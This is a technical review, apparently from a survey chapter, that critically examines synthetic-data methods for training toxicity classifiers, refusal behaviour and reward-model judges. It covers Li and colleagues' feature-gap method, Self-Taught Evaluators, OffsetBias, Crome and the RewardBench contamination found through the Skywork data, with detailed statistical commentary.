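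The bound does not guarantee a better classifier, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that ε can stay large even when the features match. Two texts can activate the same features and still differ in wording, politeness or length. The total variation distance is never above 1, so the second inequality gives no information once KL_features + ε reaches 2. Divergences add up over the words of a text, so if real and generated queries with the same features differ by an average of 0.1 per word, ε is 2 for a 20-word query. To reduce ε, Li and colleagues put fragments of real texts that activate the feature into the prompt. This probably reduces ε, but they do not measure it.

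The theory and the experiment also differ in other ways. Coverage only measures whether a feature occurs, whereas KL_features also depends on how often it occurs. The first inequality requires a loss with an upper bound, which cross-entropy does not have. Finally, the reference set stands in for D, but the test uses ToxicChat. Even generated texts that matched the red-team and helpfulness data perfectly would still differ from real chatbot queries.

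Li and colleagues bound the sampling error by √(2σ²H/n) + cH/n, where n is the number of texts, σ² and c describe how widely the losses vary, and H is the entropy of the generated dataset, a measure of how unpredictable it is. They argue that demonstration pairs lower H by making the generator's output more predictable. But a dataset that repeated one sentence 200 times would have almost no entropy. This part of the bound would then be very small, yet the dataset would be useless for training because the distance between D and D_gen would be huge. The theory therefore supports both broad coverage and predictable output, but it doesn't determine the best balance between them.

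### The scores under two kinds of training

Li and colleagues train the classifier in two ways. With LoRA, they add small trainable matrices to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and train these together with the scoring layer. With head-only training, they train just the scoring layer, as Wu and colleagues do in their experiment. The table shows AUPRC on ToxicChat in percent, with the spread over repeated runs.

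| Training data | LoRA | Head-only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97 ± 2.74 | 38.97 ± 2.74 |
| Full human dataset | 49.59 ± 2.29 | 44.31 ± 1.14 |
| Magpie | 44.18 ± 4.61 | 37.97 ± 0.35 |
| Evol-Instruct | 49.47 ± 3.35 | 45.07 ± 0.96 |
| SAO | 50.51 ± 3.04 | 42.76 ± 0.50 |
| Alpaca | 50.59 ± 3.43 | – |
| Self-Instruct | – | 44.15 ± 0.73 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 50.86 ± 3.44 | 43.68 ± 0.93 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.11 ± 6.36 | 45.43 ± 0.88 |
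| SynAlign | 58.83 ± 3.80 | 42.68 ± 0.48 |
| Missing features | 62.60 ± 4.41 | 49.12 ± 0.49 |

The eight methods between the human dataset and the last row are earlier ways of generating training data, and each supplied the same number of texts. Evol-Instruct, for example, repeatedly rewrites instructions to make them harder, while SynAlign tries to match the distribution of a set of real examples. Several methods were designed for general instructions, so their scores also depend on how well the researchers adapted them to toxic queries.

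The paper emphasises the 23.63-point gain over the baseline under LoRA, but the baseline has the same score and spread in the LoRA and head-only columns. Two different training procedures are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so either one column repeats the other's result or the baseline involves no fine-tuning. In both cases, the 23.63 points may include the effect of changing the training method, which can be considerable, since LoRA alone raises the score of the full human dataset by 5.28 points. The head-only gain of 10.15 points is a safer estimate of what the generated queries contribute, provided that the baseline is a head-only result.

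The comparison with the full human dataset avoids this problem because LoRA and head-only training each have their own result for it. The generated queries lead by 13.01 points under LoRA and by 4.81 in head-only training. If the reference set is a tenth of the data, the full dataset has about 86,000 examples, compared with two hundred generated queries. The generated queries may do better partly because labelling by source marks harmless red-team messages as toxic. The generated queries are also short and self-contained, like the opening messages in ToxicChat, whereas the red-team data include replies from the middle of conversations.

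The method leads its best rival by a similar margin in both settings, but the lead in head-only training is much more reliable. Under LoRA, the method scores 3.77 points above SynAlign, and both scores have spreads of about 4. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4, so chance could easily produce a lead of this size. In head-only training, the method scores 3.69 points above Prismatic Synthesis, and the spreads are below 1. The order of the rivals also changes between settings, with SynAlign second under LoRA but second to last among the generation methods in head-only training. The spreads probably reflect repeated training on the same generated texts, in which case they leave out the variation from generating a new set.

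### What the controls say about coverage

To test whether the autoencoder is needed, Li and colleagues replaced its features with clusters of similar embeddings and generated texts for clusters with few examples. This gave an AUPRC of 45.57%. Generating texts for randomly chosen autoencoder features gave 50.61%, while generating them for relevant features missing from the data gave 62.60%. Texts for random features therefore produced about half of the total gain over the baseline, slightly more than the full human dataset did. Much of the improvement seems to come simply from having the generator write short, explicitly toxic queries about varied subjects.

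The remaining 12 points suggest that the choice of features matters too, but random features may differ from the selected ones in two ways. They may be irrelevant to toxicity, such as the one for the word "According", and they may already be present in the seed data. Isolating the second factor would require generating the same number of texts for relevant features that the seed data already cover. If these texts worked equally well, looking for gaps would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues state that their toxicity experiments use head-only training unless they specify otherwise, but the two controls are presumably LoRA results, since they are listed next to the LoRA score of 62.60%. If they were head-only results, the random features would score higher than the full method, whose head-only score is 49.12%.

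The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from varying it while keeping the generator and the procedure the same. In head-only training, AUPRC was 45.60% when the texts targeted 30% of the missing features, 46.62% for 60% and 49.12% for all of them. The number of texts grew with the number of features, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with 200 texts each time. They report on their project page that the larger number of texts added only half a point at 30%, so covering more features accounts for about three points. Writing two texts for every missing feature instead of one raised the score from 49.12% to 49.16%.

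Li and colleagues also compared datasets from different generation methods and found a correlation of 0.95 between coverage and AUPRC. They do not state how many datasets they included. The LoRA comparison has eight generated datasets, and with that many the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.74 to 0.99. Magpie, the weakest method under LoRA, has a coverage of about 49.5%, and the missing-feature method has the highest coverage and the highest score. Coverage predicted AUPRC better here than simple measures of variety did, such as the share of distinct words, which had a correlation of −0.58 with AUPRC. But the methods also differ in many other ways, so the correlation could arise even if coverage itself had little effect. For example, a generator that writes unmistakably toxic queries will activate more toxicity features and also give the classifier clearer examples.

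Another set of tests introduced errors into GPT-4o-mini's annotations.

| Change | Features covered | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.78% | 62.60% |
| 10% of relevance ratings flipped | 77.10% | 61.55% |
| 20% of relevance ratings flipped | 72.90% | 59.69% |
| 20% of descriptions cut short | 78.97% | 61.75% |
| 20% of descriptions swapped for those of other features | 70.56% | 58.85% |

The score falls by at most 3.75 points, so the method tolerates a fair number of annotation errors. Li and colleagues add that it stays ahead of every rival, though in the last row its lead is 0.02 points. The tests cover the ratings and descriptions of features, but not the more familiar kind of label noise, in which a harmless generated query is labelled "toxic".

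Some technical choices have little effect on the score. Doubling the number of autoencoder features changes it by 0.07 points, and reducing the number to a quarter lowers it by 2.86. Weighting features by how often they are active gives 61.74%, and weighting them by how strongly they are active gives 63.01%. With spreads of about 4 points, these differences are too small to show that any of the three versions of coverage is better.

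### Generators, backbones and full fine-tuning

The choice of generator has a larger effect. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries instead of Llama 3.1 8B, head-only AUPRC fell from 49.12% to 44.90%, slightly below Prismatic Synthesis. Li and colleagues think queries work better when the generator and classifier are based on the same model. GPT-4o-mini may also have toned down the queries, since it was prompted for openly harmful content and a more cautious model might comply only partly.

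The 49.12% score is also the best from five temperature settings, which control how random the generator's word choices are. At the other four, Llama's queries scored between 46.40% and 47.80%, which reduces the lead over the best rival to between 1.0 and 2.4 points. If the researchers chose the temperature by looking at ToxicChat scores, the rivals may not have had the same advantage.

The queries also help models from other families. Li and colleagues used the features and queries from Llama to train classifiers based on the open models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, again training only the head.

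| Language model | Baseline | With generated queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.97 ± 2.74 | 49.12 ± 0.49 | 10.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.66 ± 6.80 | 47.23 ± 0.91 | 19.57 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.44 ± 3.40 | 68.20 ± 0.88 | 16.76 |

All three gains are well above the spreads, so it is unlikely that the queries work only because of a peculiarity of Llama. The comparison has no rival data for Mistral and Qwen2, so it does not show whether the features were necessary. Switching from Llama to Qwen2 with the same queries adds 19 points, more than any change of generation method in head-only training. Qwen2 scores higher with a frozen language model than Llama does with LoRA. Qwen2 gained a further 1.60 to 5.13 points, depending on the generator, when the target features came from Llama instead of Qwen2 itself. For Llama, Mistral's features worked best.

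When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all or a large part of Llama, AUPRC was clearly lower than with LoRA. They attribute this to overfitting. With only about 200 toxic examples, a model with billions of adjustable weights can learn accidental properties of the examples, perhaps the generator's writing style, instead of general signs of harm. Results from so small a dataset are therefore likely to depend on how much of the model is trained.

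Li and colleagues also ran a second round, starting from a classifier that had reached 61.08% AUPRC after the first. They found 113 features that were still missing and generated queries for them. The new queries activated 72 of these features, and further training raised AUPRC to 64.18%. The 3.10-point improvement is encouraging, but the classifier also received more data and training. Without a control that adds the same number of ordinary toxic queries, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from targeting the missing features.

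### The test queries and the meaning of "toxic"

Li and colleagues' project page gives 7.33% as the toxic share of all 10,165 ToxicChat queries, which confirms that the figure describes the complete dataset and not their test queries. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), another paper on recognising toxic prompts, lists 384 toxic queries in the training half and 362 in the test half, which together make up 7.34% of the dataset. Chance level on the human-labelled test queries is therefore 12.7%, and 62.60% is about five times chance, whereas the 7.33% share would suggest more than eight times.

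This correction does not affect the comparison between training sets, which are all tested on the same queries, but it does matter for comparisons with dedicated guard models. *Toxicity Detection for Free* calculates AUPRC on the complete test half, including the automatically labelled queries, where chance is 7.1%. *GradSafe* uses an earlier release of ToxicChat, and *Llama Guard* includes a description of ToxicChat's own categories in the model's prompt. A difference of a few points between a score in one of these papers and Li and colleagues' score could come from the setup alone. Li and colleagues do not test a guard model or a classifier trained on ToxicChat's training half, so their comparison does not show whether 62.60% is good for a working moderation system. *Toxicity Detection for Free* also measures how many toxic queries a classifier catches when it may flag only 1% or 0.1% of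 harmless ones, which is more informative than AUPRC for a chatbot with mostly harmless traffic.

The generated queries may also rest on a different definition of toxicity from ToxicChat's. One feature represents cheating in exams, and its query asks "how do people cheat on tests without getting in trouble?" and then requests help with writing a story about it. GPT-4o-mini rated the feature as clearly relevant, although the guidelines it received don't mention cheating. They list violent and non-violent crimes, sexual crimes, defamation, theft of intellectual property, requests for private information, contempt for groups of people, self-harm and erotica. ToxicChat leaves such cases to its annotators, who might well have considered a student's question about cheating harmless.

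If they did, training on this query would push similar harmless queries up the ranking and reduce AUPRC. This mismatch cannot explain why the method scores well, but the guidelines could match ToxicChat unusually well in other respects. *CourtGuard* found many borderline sexual and erotic queries in its audit of ToxicChat, and the guidelines count any attempt to find erotica as toxic. A rival generator without such guidelines may never produce this kind of example, so some of the method's lead could come from a more suitable definition of toxicity rather than from searching for missing features. Separate scores for sexual, violent and other toxic queries would help distinguish the two explanations, but Li and colleagues report only the overall AUPRC.

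### Feature-guided data for refusal training

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies a related idea to the chatbot itself. The team released sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models and used feature descriptions to generate safety training data. This data is meant to teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Training on feature-guided data gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72.00% for randomly generated data. The two sides moved in opposite directions.

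| Measure | Random generation | Feature-guided generation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 36.0% | 20.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Safety accuracy | 72.00% | 77.75% |

The accuracy figures match the average of the share of harmless requests answered and the share of attacks resisted. This is (64.0 + 80.0) / 2 = 72.00 for random generation and (79.5 + 76.0) / 2 = 77.75 for feature-guided generation. The whole gain came from the fall in over-refusal, which added 7.75 points, while the rise in successful attacks took away 2.00.

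Compared with random data, the feature-guided data reduced refusals of harmless requests by 15.5 percentage points but increased successful attacks by 4.0 points. A developer who considers a successful attack more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal would therefore prefer the chatbot trained on random data. The feature-guided data are probably the better choice for a general-purpose assistant that refuses more than a third of harmless requests, but they may not be for a system whose answers could help someone cause serious harm.

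## Self-Taught Evaluators: a judge trained on generated better and worse answers

Language models can also generate preference pairs, from which another model learns to judge answers. In an experiment at Meta, *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) produced the worse answer in each pair by changing the prompt. They generated pairs for about 20,000 prompts and trained a language model on them without human preference labels. The model's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, an early sign that generated preference data could match human labels on this benchmark.

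### A written verdict instead of a score

The trained model is a judge that takes the prompt and both answers together, writes a comparison and ends with a verdict, "A" or "B", whereas a standard reward model scores each answer separately. The judge learns to reproduce, word by word, sample judgments that reached the right verdict, and does not use the Bradley-Terry loss.

People can read the judge's reasons, but the judge is slower than a reward model and harder to use for ranking. A reward model can rank 16 answers with 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. The judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't happen with scores. The final judge was more accurate when the better answer came second (91.1%) than when it came first (85.5%).

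### How a changed prompt produces a worse answer

The procedure has five steps:

1. Mixtral, an open language model from the company Mistral, sorts user prompts from WildChat by type. The researchers keep 20,582 that call for reasoning.
2. Mixtral answers each prompt. This becomes the chosen answer.
3. Mixtral writes a closely related prompt with a different meaning, together with a good answer to it. That answer becomes the rejected answer to the original prompt.
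4. A model judges the pair 15 times. The researchers keep one judgment that agrees with the known order, and drop the pair if none does.
5. They fine-tune Llama 3 70B on these judgments. The resulting judge writes the judgments for the next round, in which training starts again from the original Llama.

Mixtral also wrote the judgments for the first round, so the judge is self-taught only from the second round on.

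If the prompt is about getting red wine out of a carpet and the changed prompt is about a wooden table, it is clear which answer is better. Self-Taught Evaluators prints a less clear example, in which a user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". The chosen answer calculates (16,200 − 12,000) / 12,000 and gives a percentage difference of 35%. The rejected answer does the same calculation but calls the result a percentage increase. The judge gives both answers full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, takes one more point off the rejected answer for less precise wording, and picks the chosen one. This verdict matches the known order, so the judgment can go into the training set. But both answers are correct, and "percentage increase" is arguably the better name for this calculation, so the judge is learning to justify a preference that has no real basis.

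Step 4 does little to remove such pairs, because a pair survives if at least one of 15 verdicts agrees with the label. If the two answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, the chance of this is 1 − 0.5^15, or over 99.99%. Even if the judge picks the labelled answer only 10% of the time, the pair survives with probability 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. The filter ensures that the saved reasoning ends in the intended verdict, which can still be wrong.

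### Scores by round

The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent. The last row gives the score of a judge that Wang and colleagues trained, starting from the same Llama model, on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 70B | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
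| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, 4 rounds | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The reported gain of 12.9 points is slightly too large because the original model's 75.4% includes the Prior Sets, while the trained judges' scores are plain averages of the four categories. The original model's plain average is 76.1%, which makes the gain 12.3 points.

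Almost all of the gain comes from Chat-Hard, which rose by 25.3 points, and Safety, which rose by 22.3. Most of the Safety gain came in the first round, whereas Chat-Hard kept improving. The lead over the judge trained on human labels comes entirely from Chat and Chat-Hard. The two judges score about the same on Safety, and the one trained on human labels scores 4.1 points higher on Reasoning. Nvidia's conventional reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 and also based on Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8%, so writing out a judgment did not give better results than producing only a score.

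The judge improved less on tests that measure agreement with human preferences. Agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human votes, and from 65.5% to 71.0% on held-out HelpSteer2 examples.

### Safety gains without safety prompts

Wang and colleagues also trained judges for a single round on pairs from different sources.

| Source of the pairs | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
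|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Anthropic's red-team comparisons | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| School mathematics | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| WildChat, coding | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| WildChat, reasoning | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

Safety-related prompts raised the Safety score by 17.8 points, but coding prompts raised it by 16.1 and reasoning prompts by 15.0, so most of the gain did not require safety-related prompts. In the red-team row, the answers and preferences both came from Anthropic's dataset and only the written judgments were new, so that row does not test generated answers.

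It is unclear why coding prompts help a judge with safety. The original Llama scored only three points above the 66.2% that a judge would get by always choosing the refusal, which is the better answer in 490 of the 740 Safety pairs in the breakdown by Lambert and colleagues. Practice in comparing answers carefully may have been enough to correct some obvious mistakes. The score also depends on which model wrote the judgments. For the same Mixtral answers, Safety was 85.7% when Mixtral wrote the first-round judgments and 72.8% when Llama wrote them, yet it was 85.0% when Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments. A change unrelated to safety content can thus move the Safety score by almost 13 points, which makes the differences of one to three points between the red-team, coding and reasoning prompts hard to interpret.

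### Relevance, truth and harm

The rejected answer is a competent answer to another question. It is usually true and harmless, so the judge can choose correctly by checking which answer fits the prompt, without having to detect false claims or dangerous instructions.

RewardBench tests this skill directly. The changed-prompt construction comes from LLMBar, a test for judges that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They paired an answer that followed the instruction with a more polished answer to a similar instruction, and checked every pair by hand. Lambert and colleagues took 226 of the 456 Chat-Hard pairs from the two parts of LLMBar built this way. Untrained judges do badly on these pairs. According to figures in *CARMO* (2024), a paper on generating criteria for judges, Llama 3.1 70B was right on 47.4% of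 the 134 pairs whose similar prompt came from an existing dataset, and on 70.7% of the 92 pairs whose similar prompt was written by GPT-4. These two groups account for about 97 of its 136 errors on Chat-Hard. A judge trained on the same construction could therefore gain many points on Chat-Hard without improving at spotting falsehoods.

Wang and colleagues do not report scores for these parts of Chat-Hard, and their results by source are mixed. The mathematics pairs, in which the rejected answer has a wrong solution, gave the largest gain in Reasoning and none in Chat-Hard. The changed reasoning prompts raised Chat-Hard the most. But the coding prompts, apparently changed in the same way, lowered it by 3.0 points, so the construction alone does not explain the gain.

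Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a bad answer to the original prompt. The resulting judge scored 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for changed prompts. A likely reason is that models struggle to write convincing bad answers on request. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for convincing but unhelpful answers while building LLMBar, it mostly wrote ones that were either correct or obviously wrong.

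Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly with *OffsetBias*, a dataset of 8,504 preference pairs. In 3,062 pairs, the rejected answer responds to a changed prompt. In the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, as too easy to teach much. They added the rest to 268,000 human preferences, trained a judge based on Llama 3 8B, and left out one type of pair at a time.

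| Training data | LLMBar | Helpful, honest, harmless | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
| Without changed-prompt pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Without planted-error pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Leaving out the changed-prompt pairs lowered the LLMBar score by 14.2 points and had almost no effect on the other tests, while leaving out the planted errors lowered every score by three to five points. This is good evidence that changed prompts mainly teach a judge to recognise off-topic answers, at least when it has already learned from a large set of human preferences.

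### Changing one quality at a time

Later work tries to control more precisely how the two answers differ. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that make a reward model rely less on irrelevant attributes from methods that make it respond more to relevant ones. RRM takes the first approach by adding comparisons with answers written for other prompts. Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), takes the second approach but also uses ties to discourage reliance on style.

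For Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factuality, and rewrites the answer with one of them improved or damaged. The better version is the chosen answer. A second kind of pair puts two answers under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. If Δ is the gap between their scores, the loss for a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If the prompt is about income tax and both answers are about carpets, neither is any use, so a reward model is penalized for scoring the longer one higher. In Wang and colleagues' data, by contrast, one answer always fits the prompt better by design.

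Srivastava and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the open model Gemma 2 9B and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 79.14 |
| With RRM | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 83.46 |
| With Crome | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 85.46 |

Answers from other prompts improved Chat-Hard scores the most, while changes to single qualities improved Safety scores far more. Crome also scored 6.5 and 9.9 points higher than RRM on Safety with two smaller base models. This fits the OffsetBias result, although RRM and Crome differ in more than the type of rejected answer. When the researchers used the reward models to choose among several chatbot answers, Crome let fewer harmful answers through, with a similar refusal rate for harmless requests.

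### Tests that alter wording or style

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can judge an answer's content regardless of its style. Each prompt has correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from concise to detailed with formatting. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in the Easy comparisons and less elaborate in the Hard ones. Even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on the Hard comparisons.

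*ReasonGRM* (2025), a paper on judges that reason at length, reports scores for a later Self-Taught Evaluator based on Llama 3.1 70B. Training raised its overall RM-Bench accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5%. Easy accuracy rose from 74.7% to 80.2% and Hard accuracy from 54.1% to 59.7%. The gap between them stayed at about 20.5 points, so training did not make the judge less sensitive to style. Accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 67.3% to 65.7%.

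The judge's RM-Bench Safety score rose from 83.0% to 90.4%, but both of its harmlessness scores fell by about a point on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 everyday scenarios.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judge on JudgeBench, where the better answer is objectively correct and the worse one is a plausible mistake. The judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. It scored 48.3%, compared with 50.3% for Llama without this training. A judge that had learned to check facts and reasoning should have improved on this test.

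Planted errors do not solve every style problem either. Park and colleagues combined an existing reward model with one trained partly on OffsetBias. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 82.4% on test cases where the wrong answer is much longer. It fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on cases where the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge, such as the usual meaning of an idiom. Each figure comes from only a few dozen comparisons, but the fall is large. Park and colleagues warn that counterexamples to one bias can create the opposite bias.

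*reWordBench* (2025) paraphrases RewardBench examples or adds irrelevant text to them, without changing which answer is better. The top reward models on RewardBench all proved brittle to these changes. In Srivastava and colleagues' reconstruction of this test, an ordinary reward model fell from 80.6% on the original wording to 60.0%, RRM from 82.5% to 64.7%, and Crome from 85.2% to 67.9%. RRM and Crome reduced the loss only from about 21 points to 18 and 17.

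### Later judges and reward models

Saha and colleagues reused 17,588 of the generated pairs to train a new judge, adding 4,141 mathematics pairs with correct and incorrect solutions. The judge writes a plan before comparing the answers, and it learns from the contrast between judgments with right and wrong verdicts. It scored 93.9% on RewardBench. A version trained on only 2,500 mathematics prompts, without any pairs made by changing prompts, scored 90.5%, compared with 86.8% when it only imitated successful judgments. The training method therefore matters at least as much as the way the worse answers are generated.

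The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still described judges as generally behind conventional reward models on such tests. By June 2026 the difference was small. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 86.2% over three newer benchmarks for its best judge and 85.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On RM-Bench, the judge scored 91.5% and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 92.8%, both about 20 points above the Self-Taught Evaluator.

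## Prompt overlap and new test prompts: from RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Skywork-Reward-V2 succeeds two reward models that Skywork AI released in September 2024, one of which led the RewardBench leaderboard that October. The benchmark's lead author then found that more than a fifth of the test prompts overlapped with prompts in the two models' training data. A language model had generated most of the overlapping training prompts, and nobody had knowingly copied them from the benchmark.

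### The Skywork training pairs

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) set out to show that a small, carefully chosen set of preference pairs can beat a large one. They started with about 378,000 public pairs and kept 81,973.

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | What decided which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | Llama models | ArmoRM, an existing reward model |
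| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | A rule: refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones |

Magpie supplies 73% of the pairs, and language models wrote all of its text. The Magpie method gives a chatbot only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The chatbot continues the text by writing a message a user might send, then answers it. ArmoRM scores five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the chosen and rejected answers.

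To select among the Magpie pairs, the Skywork team averaged ArmoRM's scores for the two answers in each pair, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics and coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. They selected safety pairs differently, because adding all the adversarial ones, in which the request is disguised, reduced general accuracy by more than it improved safety. They kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the reward model judged correctly, which improved safety with little loss of general accuracy.

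The larger of the two reward models, built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored 93.8% on RewardBench after training on the selected pairs. The same base model scored 92.6% when trained on all 378,000 pairs and 88.1% when trained on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs. The choice of sources therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the 5.7-point lead over the older mixture, and the selection within those sources for the other 1.2.

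Nearly all of that lead was in Chat-Hard, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 91.4%. OffsetBias may explain much of this gain, because many of its pairs use the same changed-prompt construction as half of the Chat-Hard pairs. A search for shared prompts would not detect this kind of similarity.

### How test prompts reach generated data

Nathan Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, published the script that found the overlap. It lists every run of 7 to 13 words in each prompt and reports a match if a test prompt and a training prompt share at least one run. The script ignores the answers, so a match does not mean that the training data contained the test's answers or labels. Added up by category, its counts are:

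| Category | Test prompts with a match | Share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 of 358 | 10% |
| Chat-Hard | 41 of 456 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 of 740 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 530 of 1,431 | 37% |

These 673 test prompts match 5,402 training prompts, about eight each, so some matches are probably stock phrases, perhaps from mathematics problems. Others are clearly the same text, such as a request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

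Lambert had not expected a Magpie dataset to contain test prompts. Llama 3.1 405B generated the affected part, and Lambert suspects that Meta had trained this model on some of those prompts. A chatbot trained on a prompt may reproduce it when it writes a user's message, so the new dataset can contain test prompts even if the people who built it never looked at the test.

Prompts can also overlap through public collections. LLMBar took some prompts from popular training sets such as Alpaca, and RewardBench took them from LLMBar. Someone who trains a generator on Alpaca or borrows its prompts can therefore end up with RewardBench prompts without ever using RewardBench.

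The Skywork team removed the matching Magpie pairs that came from Llama 3.1 405B, which left about 77,000 pairs, and retrained both models. The smaller model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, and the larger one from 93.8% to 94.3%. Scores on Reasoning, which had the most overlap, rose by 0.5 and 2.0 points. If the shared prompts had inflated the scores, removing them should have lowered the scores.

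The cleaned data still matched 460 test prompts because the team had not cleaned the other sources. Removing those matches too barely changed the scores. The 700,000-pair mixture is further evidence that overlap was not the main cause, since it matches 800 test prompts but produced lower scores. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, may still have seen the test prompts if Meta trained its Llama models on them, and cleaning the preference pairs cannot undo that.

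A score can also be inflated without any shared prompts if developers repeatedly try different selections of data and keep whichever does best on the benchmark. The larger Skywork model reached 96.8% after further filtering and the addition of 20,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues held this version back for more testing and wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

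The same doubt applies to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose flagship model was trained on 40 million pairs and scored 97.8% on RewardBench. Skywork has not released these pairs, so outsiders cannot search them for test prompts. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, the first author of the HelpSteer2 paper, tried an indirect test on 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench. The prompts include an instruction for the chatbot to repeat the letter of its final answer five times, for example "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is correct.

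The flagship model's accuracy fell 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship's larger drop suggests that it had adapted to the format of these questions. It does not prove that the test questions were in its training data, which Wang describes only as a possibility. Wang also notes that a search for shared word sequences misses paraphrased prompts and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. A language model can easily produce both, so a generated dataset can pass Lambert's test and still contain altered versions of benchmark questions.

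### New prompts and four answers

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased messages that people had sent to chatbots. They checked the prompts against twenty widely used tests and found no overlap. They kept 1,865 of about 3,000 prompts, in six categories. In every category except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Random scoring would do this 25% of the time, compared with 50% with only two answers.

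| Category | Prompts | What separates right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meeting a checkable condition, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Declining the request, at least in part |
| Focus | 495 | Answering the actual prompt and not a rewritten one |
| Ties | 102 | Being one of several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow |

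In the Ties category, the reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores.

The prompts are mostly new, but language models generated most of the answers, many of them deliberately wrong. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues combined natural mistakes with subtle errors that they had told models to make. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural mistakes. A model trained on planted errors may therefore learn to spot them without getting equally good at spotting natural ones.

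For Focus, Malik and colleagues followed LLMBar and had a language model rewrite the prompt, so this category again favours reward models trained on changed prompts. They also trained reward models from the same base, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model from Ai2. The best one trained on the Skywork pairs scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while the best one trained on 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o scored 71.3% and 74.3%. The two datasets differ in many ways, but the result fits the earlier evidence that training on changed prompts helps reward models judge relevance more than it helps them judge factual accuracy.

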